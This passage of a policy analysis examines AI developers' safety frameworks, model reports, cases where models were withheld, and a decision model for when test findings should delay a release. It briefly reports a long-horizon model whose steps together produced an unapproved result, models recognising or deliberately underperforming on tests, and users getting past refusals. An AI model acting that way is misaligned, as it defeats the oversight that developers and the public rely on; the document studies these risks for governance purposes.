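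Anthropic's reply is correct about internal use. A company that withholds a model from customers can still have it write code, run experiments and help train its successor. That work may give the model access to the company's own systems, which an ordinary customer's chatbot never has. Unreleased models carried out the July attack. Anthropic was worried enough about an early version of Mythos Preview to hold a 24-hour alignment review before allowing wide internal use, and the model passed.

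*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes OpenAI's experience in July with a model that could work alone for long periods. Evaluations before deployment had missed some failures that then appeared in internal use. In one example, each of the model's steps looked acceptable, but together they led to a result that nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused internal use and built new evaluations from what had happened.

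Outsiders know little about such decisions. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that internal models "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). He also thought that companies' published evaluations might not reflect how they use the models themselves. Keeping the most dangerous models in-house would therefore hide more of the risk from customers and independent testers, unless outsiders get access through something like an embedded assessment.

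### Five features compared

Six cases are enough for a rough comparison, but too few to estimate how much each feature matters. The cost entries are judgements because neither company has published figures for lost sales.

| Case | Before release | Who had private access | Threshold set beforehand | Available fix | Cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4 | Yes | Anthropic and Apollo | None known for scheming | More training | Probably low |
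| Biological safeguards, 2025 | Yes | Developers and invited testers | Yes | Filters and security | Low, as the products still launched |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Yes | Anthropic, then partners | None that required the restriction | Limited access while others repaired software | Moderate, as general sales had to wait |
| Astra, August 2026 | Yes | OpenAI | Yes | Filters, monitoring and isolation | Several weeks' delay |
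| September pause | Yes | OpenAI | No published trigger | Closing the network gap | 11 days of frontier training |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Yes | OpenAI | An internal bar, with no published pass mark | No quick one | A missed October launch |

All six findings came before public release, from people with private access. Early timing and private access may well help, because a company can change an unreleased model without taking anything away from customers. But they are not enough on their own, since both were also present when OpenAI launched the flattering version of GPT-4o and when its staff let the July tests continue after an alert.

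None of the six cases began with a published finding by an independent tester, so they do little to contradict the Belfer Center's count. They suggest that companies respond more readily to evidence they gathered or invited themselves. This could be because companies trust that evidence more and get it earlier, or because they mainly publicise the cases in which they acted on it.

Thresholds had the most visible effect when results were uncertain. In the biological cases and at first with Astra, "we cannot rule it out" was enough to trigger action. Companies also acted without a published threshold on Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra, but in both cases managers already considered the evidence strong.

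A fix was available in five of the six cases, which probably explains much of the pattern. Anthropic could retrain Opus 4, and OpenAI could close a network gap. The British police also had a partial fix for their face search, but dropped it because it gave them fewer leads. A fix seems to help most when the people who must apply it can accept the consequences.

OpenAI reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) relays the company's argument that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind its rivals. But most of the delays lasted days or weeks, and OpenAI had a newer Astra model on sale by mid-November.

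The sample is small, covers only two companies and rests mostly on their own descriptions. Companies have much more reason to publicise restraint than to describe a test result that they discussed and then set aside. Neither company is publicly known to have given up a whole line of models because of a test result, so these cases provide little evidence of what either would do if the safe choice required that.

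## What safety frameworks and model reports commit companies to do

The biological safeguards of 2025 and the restrictions on Astra both followed rules that the companies had written in advance. Such published rules mostly specify who will decide and what they will consider. They are usually not exact enough for an outsider to predict the decision from a test result.

A safety framework is supposed to link a test to a decision in four steps. The developer tests for a dangerous ability, compares the result with a threshold, adds the safeguards that the threshold calls for, and decides whether those safeguards are good enough to go ahead. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) describe the ideal rule in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. If a measure of risk reaches a set level, a measure of safeguard effectiveness must also reach a set level, or the company pauses.

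A hypothetical rule of this kind could apply when a company tests novices who use its model to attempt a harmless stand-in for making a weapon. If the novices get more than 60% of the steps right, the company may not release the model until expert attackers have tried for 200 hours to get past its filters and failed. Anyone with both results could tell whether the company had followed the rule.

### A biological result under OpenAI's framework

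Under version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, a model reaches the "High" biological threshold if it can give people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI judges "meaningful" by comparison with the tools people had in 2021. If a new model does unusually well on an automated test of troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses, that is evidence under the framework that it may have reached the threshold.

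OpenAI tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, gives it the best supporting software available, and treats the score as a lower bound on what determined users could get out of it. For each automated test, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score suggesting that the model may have reached a capability threshold. The framework does not include these scores.

The results go to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. A high score alone doesn't determine the group's finding, which also "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The group can find that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for a deeper study, such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory trial.

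If the group rates the model High, the model needs a Safeguards Report, which covers how the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each kind of harm, how well they work and the remaining risk. OpenAI might argue that the model reliably refuses dangerous requests, that monitors would catch abusers in time, or that only trustworthy customers will have access. OpenAI also chooses the pass mark for each safeguard as part of the same process. The group then recommends release, asks for more tests or calls for stronger safeguards.

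The "CEO or a person designated by them" makes the final decision and is responsible for "accepting any residual risks". This executive appoints the group's members and can decide without them, since the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The board can reverse the decision.

The High result therefore commits OpenAI to holding the model back until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. But the company has not defined "sufficiently" in a way outsiders could check, and the executive responsible for its sales also decides whether the safeguards are sufficient.

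A result at the next level, "Critical", seems to give OpenAI less discretion. The company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. But OpenAI writes that standard, so it also controls how long the halt lasts.

This process requires much less of companies when outsiders publish findings after a release. If OpenAI finds "reasonable evidence that our safeguards are not working as expected", it promises to check the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. It sets no deadline for this and does not promise to answer the tester or change anything. OpenAI could therefore follow its framework without responding publicly to a serious outside finding. Developers gave no public response to most such findings that the Belfer Center counted.

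OpenAI's safety framework covers only harms that would kill or seriously injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Bias audits and many other findings therefore fall outside it, however solid the evidence.

### Anthropic's current policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, ties tests less closely to thresholds. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in detail beforehand "what evaluations will determine whether risk thresholds have been passed". Instead, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months with its arguments about how dangerous its models are and whether their benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer make the "ultimate determination" about the report and any plans for development or release.

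These reports depend heavily on argument. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) claims that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" in the models it covers. It also warns that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Two experts could read the same evidence and disagree about whether "very unlikely" is right.

Anthropic makes a firmer commitment for evaluation results about biological weapons. If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the protections it introduced with Claude Opus 4, whatever other companies do.

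The threshold for automated AI research shows why exact rules are hard to write. A model can cross it by contributing to a doubling of the pace of AI progress. If developers normally achieve a ninefold "effective scaleup" in a year (three times the computing power, used three times as efficiently), a year at double pace would bring two years' worth, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold. But measuring a doubling requires a baseline, and the right baseline is unclear if progress holds steady only because AI tools make up for a slowdown elsewhere. Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July, when it decided that this case would not count. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

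### Grades for the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, graded the safety frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave quotations and reasons for all 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores measure only written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has promised.

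The researchers find company decisions hard to predict mainly because the wording is vague. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including a pause in development. A company that writes that it "may consider" pausing after a bad result can still launch the model without breaking its commitment. Thresholds often depend on words like "severe" with no measurement attached, and every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Companies also tend to promise to develop safeguards instead of naming them, and it is often unclear who has the final say or a veto.

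Vague promises are also hard to enforce. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. Company lawyers may well prefer vague wording for this reason.

The youth of the field explains only some of the low scores. A company that adopted the best practice found among the 12 on every criterion would score 51%, almost three times the median. The gap was widest for governance, where such a company would score 75% and the median was 20%. For analysing and evaluating risk, the figures were 28% and 17%. Nobody yet knows how to measure some AI risks well, but a company can appoint a risk officer or bring in auditors without new research. Only Anthropic documented a position similar to an executive risk officer, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal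 audit.

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers what companies do as well as what they commit to, seven experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. No company got an overall grade above C+. For safety frameworks, Anthropic got a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−, while the other five got a D or lower. The institute reports that xAI has no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a deployment decision. It could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release independently of the executives. It recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group.

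The two sets of grades agree partly because they share material. The institute used SaferAI's indicators for frameworks and drew on its evidence, though its own panel did the grading. The overall grades also depend partly on a company's politics, since one indicator is whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence development for now, but that indicator does not affect the framework grades.

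### What model reports leave out

To find out whether a model has reached a threshold, outsiders have to look at its model report. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM reporting standard in October 2025. These reports were among the most detailed of that spring. Two of the researchers scored most tests independently, all three settled disagreements together, and the companies had a chance to object.

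Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met, fully or partly, by at least one report. No report met any of the other seven, even in part. One of those seven is that developers should state concretely what result would refute their conclusion about the model's capabilities.

This omission matters a great deal for outside testers. A developer that concludes that its model gives novices no meaningful help with biological weapons could also state what result would make it abandon that conclusion, such as a trial in which novices with the model did a third better than novices without it. An outside team that got such a result could then hold the developer to its statement. Without such a statement, the developer can decide whether a result is important after seeing it, when the model may already be on sale.

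Other choices in these reports could hide a change in capability. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one answer from a list. On the harder version that the test's makers recommend, where the model must identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The makers' recommendation came out after OpenAI's report, but readers of the report would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this task.

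Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of six tests and plausibly level on the others, though the experts had taken a harder version of one test. Readers will probably worry more if they know that a model has matched experts than if they know only that it has improved on the last model.

The comparison covers only chemical and biological benchmarks and leaves out human uplift studies and red-teaming. Developers have published many model reports since then, and some may be better.

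*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a review from the research organisation FAR.AI, examined whether companies test models both before and after adding safeguards. Tests before safeguards help to show which threshold a model has reached, and tests afterwards show whether the safeguards work. Most companies reported only one kind. OpenAI reported both for o1, Anthropic reported only tests of versions that rarely refused, and Google reported only tests with safeguards for Gemini 1.5. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for R1.

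FAR.AI's demonstration shows why both knowledge tests and refusal rates are necessary. GPT-4o and o1 each answered 70–75% of a set of chemistry questions correctly. Bowen and colleagues then rewrote the questions as realistic requests from someone trying to make a chemical weapon. GPT-4o complied with 50% of them and o1 with less than 15%. The two models looked equally dangerous on the knowledge test alone, while refusal rates alone would not have shown how much a user could learn from either model by getting past its safeguards. The figures matter less than the method because these models are now old and the researchers had no access to versions without safeguards.

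### How commitments have changed

Companies can also rewrite a commitment before it constrains them. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) contained a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risks "below acceptable levels". Anthropic dropped this unilateral promise in a rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026. It now separates its own plans from its more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the latter that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

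Anthropic argues that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one company paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic replaced the old promise with two conditional promises to delay. Both apply only to models that cross the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic will delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own are not yet as good. Neither promise covers a close race against competitors with weak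 safety measures, when the pressure to compromise on safety would probably be greatest. Anthropic also expects to often lack the information to tell whether either promise applies.

Anthropic requires both its board and its oversight trust to approve the Risk Report if its case for going ahead in such a race depends heavily on the risks that competitors already pose. The company must also explain how the comparison with competitors affected its decision and acknowledge when its own models pose significant risks. These steps could slow a bad decision or expose it to criticism, but they do not rule one out.

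Since April 2025, if OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself in that area. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

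The protection that last condition guarantees depends on the competitor's safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests and a competitor's stop 60%. If OpenAI lowered its rate to 65%, its safeguards would still be more protective than the competitor's. OpenAI would also have to argue that the overall risk had hardly changed, but that is easier once anyone can use the competitor's model. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies could weaken their standards together if they measure their risks against one another's.

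Companies had made smaller changes before, usually with a stated reason.

| Date | Change | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic extended the longest interval between full assessments from three months to six | Frequent tests left too little time for thorough ones |
| March 2025 | Anthropic dropped a commitment to define tests for the next safety level before reaching it | Dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels |
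| April 2025 | OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework | The risk did not fit its criteria for severe harm |
| May 2025 | Anthropic stopped requiring its new security standard to cover any sophisticated insiders | Misuse through a jailbreak was more likely than theft by the few employees capable of it |

The last of these changes took effect eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that security standard to. The reason for the change is plausible, because most people who want to misuse a model have no accomplice inside the company. But the timing looks convenient, and an outsider can't easily tell whether Anthropic changed the rule because it had learned something or because the launch was close.

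OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that the company was still working on the new version. When OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level, it linked to the April 2025 framework. It therefore seems to have made its first decision about a Critical model under rules it had expected to update by then.

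### The case for flexibility

The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own as they approach their stated limits. Its reviewers describe a "moving goalpost" and argue that these retreats have "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

The companies reply that the science is not yet mature enough for fixed rules. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance, and it now considers a set list of safeguards for future models "overly rigid". This is a good reason not to make a release depend on a single score. Under such a rule, a company could have to pause because a test had become too easy, or could be allowed to release a model that had recognised the test and behaved unusually well.

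It is a much weaker reason for not saying what evidence would change the company's mind. A developer can replace its tests every few months and still write down, before running each one, which result would make it delay a launch. The need for judgement also does not explain why one executive should make the final decision on both the launch and its safety.

The argument that a company shouldn't pause unilaterally is harder to assess from documents, because it depends on what competitors would do. But it applies only to steps that would set the company back in a way competitors could exploit. Competitors would gain little if a company published what evidence would refute its safety claims, or answered outside testers by a set date.

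Anthropic has since paused the general release of new advanced models anyway, so that its safety and security measures can keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He also proposes principles for AI legislation there and writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back.

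Two days later, Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version of its policy as current. That version allows such a pause but contains no general promise to pause, so Anthropic can probably end this one as freely as it began it.

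## When a further finding should change a decision

Safety frameworks rarely specify which test result would make a company hold a model back. To write such a rule, a company would have to estimate how likely a serious flaw is, how much harm it would do, how much of that harm the company would bear, and what a delay would cost. A simple decision model that combines these four estimates helps explain why a correct and serious finding can leave a decision unchanged.

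### The developer's threshold

Suppose a developer is ready to release a product that may have a serious flaw. A delay has a definite cost but gives the developer time to fix the flaw. Assume for now that the fix always works. A developer that looks only at its own losses will delay if

p × s × H > C

where p is the probability that the product has the flaw, H is the total harm the flaw would cause, s is the share of that harm that the developer would bear (through compensation, fines and lost customers, for example), and C is the cost of the delay.

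In an invented example, H is $1,000 million, s is 0.1 and C is $20 million. The flaw would cost the developer $100 million, so it delays only if p is above 20/100, or 0.20. Someone who counted all the harm would delay if p were above 20/1,000, or 0.02. If both put p at 0.05, the developer would release the product and the other would delay it, even though they agree about the product itself.

Now a test finds evidence of the flaw with a likelihood ratio of 3. This triples the odds that the flaw exists, p/(1 − p), from 0.053 to 0.158, so the probability rises from 0.05 to 0.136. The developer's expected loss from releasing rises from $5 million to $13.6 million, but a delay still costs more.

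Whether the decision should change depends on the kind of evidence that follows. A finding from a different method that also has a ratio of 3 is enough to change it. A rerun of the same test might have a ratio of only 1.1, because a mistake in the method would probably produce the same result again.

| Evidence | p | Developer's expected loss from release | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No findings | 0.050 | $5.0 million | Release |
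| One ambiguous finding (ratio 1.5) | 0.073 | $7.3 million | Release |
| One clear finding (ratio 3) | 0.136 | $13.6 million | Release |
| The clear finding and one rerun (ratio 1.1) | 0.148 | $14.8 million | Release |
| The clear finding and five reruns | 0.203 | $20.3 million | Delay |
| Two independent clear findings | 0.321 | $32.1 million | Delay |

Five reruns get there only if each one adds as much as the last, which is generous.

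A developer can therefore ignore a correct finding because delay is expensive, because other people would bear most of the harm, because the result is weak, or because it mostly repeats an earlier one. After the clear finding in the example, the developer would delay with the same evidence if a delay cost less than $13.6 million or if the developer bore at least 15% of the harm. Better evidence would also be enough, either a ratio above 4.75 for that finding or a second independent test that agreed with it.

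### The value of information

Economists use the term "value of information" for how much better a decision-maker expects to do by choosing after seeing a result instead of before. *Rounding up the usual suspects* (Braithwaite, Ban and colleagues, 2021) explains that a study has a high value if it is likely to change decisions and those changes have large consequences. The value is zero if the decision-maker would make the same choice whatever the result.

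Suppose the test in the example flags 60% of flawed products and 20% of sound ones, which gives the ratio of 3. A flag raises p to 0.136, and no flag lowers it to 0.026. The developer releases the product in both cases. Someone who counts all the harm delays it in both cases, because even 0.026 is above 0.02. The test is therefore worth nothing to either of them.

That changes if the delay also hurts users. If they lose $60 million in benefits while they wait, the delay costs $80 million in total and the public's threshold is 0.08. The public would want the release to go ahead at 0.05 but not at 0.136. The test is now worth about $12.4 million to the public but still nothing to the developer, so a finding that should change the release decision probably won't.

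A finding that does not change a decision by itself can still make the next finding useful. Once the first flag has raised p to 0.136, a second independent test of the same quality has a 25% chance of flagging the product. If it does, the developer saves about $12.1 million on average by delaying, so the second test is worth about $3.1 million to the developer before it is run.

The value of information also depends on whether anyone can act on it. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, prove in a similar model that evaluation has no value if the repair schedule is fixed in advance. It also has no value if repairs are free and unlimited, because the firm would repair everything anyway. They studied an AI agent that interviews job applicants. Between March and August 2026, new findings arrived about every two weeks, but the firm made only three changes to the agent's behaviour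 in live interviews and cited no findings in its change log. Engineers may still have used the findings, since a serious decline that reviewers noticed in a test version never reached applicants.

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises evaluators to establish which decisions depend on a test before they build it. An outside evaluator could also ask the developer what result would change its plans. If the developer says none would, a more accurate test will not help, and the evaluator may do better to take the result to a regulator or a customer.

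### Harm that falls on other people

A share of 10% is plausible when most of the victims are not customers. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that market forces give companies a reason to prevent product accidents that harm their customers, but do much less to prevent catastrophes that harm outsiders. Very large harms reduce the share further, because a company can't pay more than it owns. A developer with $100 million in assets loses at most $100 million, whether the flaw does $1 billion or $10 billion of harm. A company that expects the government to rescue it has even less to lose.

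Victims must also connect their loss to something the company did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI harms can be hard to trace to specific design choices, partly because companies do not fully disclose how they manage risk. Several companies may also share responsibility, such as the one that developed the model and the one that built an application with it.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, treats this as the central problem of AI policy and would solve it with strict liability, under which developers pay for the harm their systems cause even if they took reasonable care. Because some catastrophes would be too large for any company to pay for, he would add punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse.

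In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. Ordinary damages come to $10 million. If the court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm is $2 billion, so each victim would get another $20 million.

Liability of this kind can make a second finding unnecessary. If the developer's share rises from 10% to 20%, its threshold falls from 0.20 to 0.10, and the first clear finding is enough. But the extra damages depend on someone's estimate of the 0.2%, and an estimate of 0.02% would cut them by 90%. Weil acknowledges that courts usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and dislike awards many times larger than the ordinary ones. His proposal also gives developers little reason to be careful if they expect no smaller accidents before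 the catastrophe.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung worry that strict liability might hold back innovation. The worry is reasonable, because a developer that pays for all the harm but captures only part of the benefit may delay too often. Weil replies that governments can reward the benefits directly, for example with grants and tax credits. That seems better than letting companies pass the cost of accidents on to strangers.

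### Weak and repeated findings

The strength of a finding depends on the question. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a test of 520 prompts that produces one harmful answer. That result has a likelihood ratio of only 1.54 in favor of a failure rate of one in 1,000 prompts over one in 2,000, about the same as the ambiguous finding in the table. But if the tester can reproduce the answer, it is close to conclusive evidence that the model can produce it. A developer and a red-teamer may disagree about the importance of the same transcript because one is asking how often the failure happens and the other is asking whether it can happen.

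A high attack success rate can also be weak evidence. Kaur imagines a red-teaming campaign that has a 90% chance of getting a harmful answer from an unsafe model and an 85% chance of getting one from an acceptable model. A success therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.85, or 1.06. If the chance with an acceptable model were only 10%, the ratio would be 9, and one success would be enough to take the developer in the example past its threshold. Testers can't calculate the ratio unless they also try the attack on models they have good reason to think are acceptable, and reports that give only a success rate omit that comparison.

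Repeated tests that have something in common provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests. Many benchmarks contain families of prompts that are variations on one template, and a model tends to answer all the prompts in a family similarly. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between answers within a family. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts count for about 153 independent ones. At that correlation, a family of any size counts for no more than ten independent prompts.

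Whole benchmarks also overlap. *BenchScope* (2026) found that a leaderboard with six scores behaved as if it had about 1.7 independent ones. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compared 54 benchmarks and selected 12, after which every remaining benchmark had a correlation of at least 0.7 with one already selected. The 0.7 cut-off is a judgement call. Both results concern how benchmarks rank models, and models may fail two tests for different reasons even when the tests rank them alike. The results show that the number of benchmarks can overstate the amount of independent evidence, but they don't provide the likelihood ratio of a second adverse finding.

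In medical research, Braithwaite and colleagues reviewed 221 studies of education and life expectancy. Better-educated people live longer, but inherited wealth could help explain both their education and their health. None of the studies measured inherited wealth, and only 5% measured social support. Another study of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without showing whether paying for education would lengthen lives. A single study that separated the effect of education from that of inherited wealth could be far more useful.

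The same reasoning applies to reassuring results. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines whether engineers overstate software's reliability when they wrongly treat a long run of successful tests as independent. If a developer gives less weight to a tenth jailbreak because it came from the same team as the others, it should therefore also give less weight to its own tenth test run that finds no problems.

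A rerun can still be worth doing. If the developer suspects the first result was a fluke, an exact repeat may have a ratio well above 1.1. A rerun after a claimed fix tests something new, because the product has changed.

### Competitors

A competitor's likely release raises the cost of delay, since customers may leave and not come back. If C rises from $20 million to $35 million, the developer's threshold rises from 0.20 to 0.35. The two independent findings raised p only to 0.321, so they are no longer enough, and the developer needs a third.

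Delay may also prevent less harm, because a competitor's product with the same flaw could hurt the same people. That reduces the value of delay more for the public than for a developer worried about its own lawsuits. If half the harm would happen anyway, the public's original threshold doubles from 0.02 to 0.04. The extra $15 million doesn't affect this threshold, because one company gains the customers another loses. At p = 0.05, someone who counts all the harm would still delay. With these numbers, the argument that somebody else will release it helps explain the developer's choice, but it would justify the release only if more than 60% of the harm were going to happen anyway.

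Companies may also respond to one another by cutting precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works without disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams.

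If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth e times the safety level. But the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at a safety level of μ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

The table applies the formulas with μ = 1, which means a team gains as much by dropping all precautions as it would from the largest possible advantage in capability.

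| Teams | Enmity | Risk of disaster if no team knows any capabilities | Risk if every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

The teams cut safety even though no outcome is worse for them than a disaster, whoever causes it. Rivalry can therefore keep a developer from acting even when the developer can't escape the harm.

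In the race model, knowing each other's capabilities adds to the danger because a leader with a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. A published capability test could have this effect if it tells competitors how close they are. But the model assumes a single race with one winner, while real developers release many AI models and lose customers gradually. It also doesn't cover news of a flaw, which might make every team more careful. The model is better evidence that racing can undermine safety than of how large the effect is.

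Liability would address only part of this problem. In Weil's example, Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn enough from it to catch up, and OpenAI then hurries and releases something harmful. No court would plausibly hold Meta responsible, so he suggests direct regulation of open models, international coordination, and exemptions from competition law that would let companies slow down together.

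### Cheap fixes and costly withdrawals

Under the delay model, a developer will make a cheap fix on little evidence. Suppose a patch costs $1 million and prevents half the harm. The developer gains from it whenever p is above 0.02, so it would apply the patch at 0.05, before anyone ran a test. A delay could then save only the remaining $50 million, so the developer's threshold for delaying would rise from 0.20 to 0.40, and two independent findings would no longer be enough to justify a delay. A narrow fix can therefore make a thorough one less likely, even if nobody intends it to.

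However, if withdrawing the product costs $150 million, no amount of further testing will lead the developer to do it, because even a certain flaw would cost the developer only $100 million. Someone who counted all the harm would withdraw the product if the probability of the flaw, p, were above 0.15.

The prediction fits the technology companies that patched published faults long before they changed how people used their products, and the British police, who dropped a less biased setting because it produced fewer leads. But this is a weak test, because nobody measured s, H or C in these cases, and it is nearly always possible to pick values afterwards that fit. For example, OpenAI gave up a planned launch when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. That decision fits the model if the summer's incidents had raised OpenAI's share of any further harm, but a launch would have been just as easy to explain.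 A proper test would require companies to write down their estimates before the results came in. Without such estimates, the model also can't be used to divide the Belfer Center's 154 unanswered findings among the four reasons for inaction.

Another assumption in the model is that a delay fixes the flaw. If the fix has only an even chance of working, the threshold doubles to 0.40. A fix can also make things worse. In April 2026 the firm that Zhang and Esposito studied switched its interviewing agent to another voice model and rewrote many of its instructions. The agent's conversations became better structured, but the rate of critical failures rose by 4.7 percentage points. A recording fault may explain part of the rise, and the comparison covers only four batches of interviews. The result is a reason to retest after a fix, but it is weak evidence of how often fixes fail.

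A developer can take a chatbot offline, but it can't recall model weights that people have downloaded, so later findings have no value for the decision to release the weights. Losing the chance to act on later findings is a further reason to wait, and the formula leaves it out.

Decision-makers may also start from the wrong estimate. Trout points to overconfidence among AI companies, a young industry with many investor-funded start-ups. A founder who starts at p = 0.01 instead of 0.05 reaches only 0.083 after two independent findings with a likelihood ratio of 3, and needs a third finding to pass 0.20. Other managers never make such a calculation or never hear of the finding.

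### Who should have to prove what

In the example, an untested product goes on sale because p starts at 0.05, below the developer's threshold of 0.20. Anyone who wants a delay has to supply the evidence. Some critics of AI evaluation want to reverse this burden of proof by requiring developers to show that a product is safe before they release it.

One argument for the change is that the developer has the best access to the product and can currently benefit from ignorance. If outsiders must prove danger, a developer that restricts their access also makes a delay less likely. Torchbearer Community's *Evaluating AI capabilities* summarises a second argument, from its co-founder Gabriel Alfour, that even perfectly trustworthy warnings matter only if someone has to act on them. Medicine provides a precedent. Kaur recalls that early drug approvals treated a lack of visible harm in small trials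 as evidence of safety, and that failures such as thalidomide led to a requirement for trials large enough to detect harm.

A developer may have difficulty producing strong enough evidence. To bring p from 0.05 down to the public's original threshold of 0.02, it needs a clean result with a likelihood ratio of 0.39 or less. Suppose a flawed model answers one prompt in 1,000 harmfully and a sound model one in 2,000. By Kaur's formula, the developer then needs about 1,900 independent prompts without a single harmful answer, or about 19,000 if both rates are ten times lower. At those lower rates, a stricter regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay would need about 92,000. Kaur concludes that, for sufficiently rare harms, no benchmark of feasible size can provide enough evidence.

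Better methods can reduce these numbers. If an expert campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign is as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts at the one-in-1,000 rate. These success rates are illustrative. To measure them, a developer would have to try the campaign on models it already knows to be unsafe or acceptable.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a test can show that a model has a capability, but a failed attempt does not show that it lacks one. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one type of software flaw. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. A developer that had offered the first score as proof of safety would have been badly wrong. They consider the problem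 worse for models that might act against their developers' wishes, because such a model could deliberately do badly on a test.

If proof means near-certainty from tests alone, reversing the burden of proof would effectively ban some models. Supporters may accept that where the possible harm is catastrophic, but it would be hard to justify for a hiring tool whose errors an employer can find and correct. A requirement that scales with the possible harm seems more defensible. Anthropic and OpenAI applied a limited version of this in 2025, when they added safeguards against biological risks because they could not rule out the danger.

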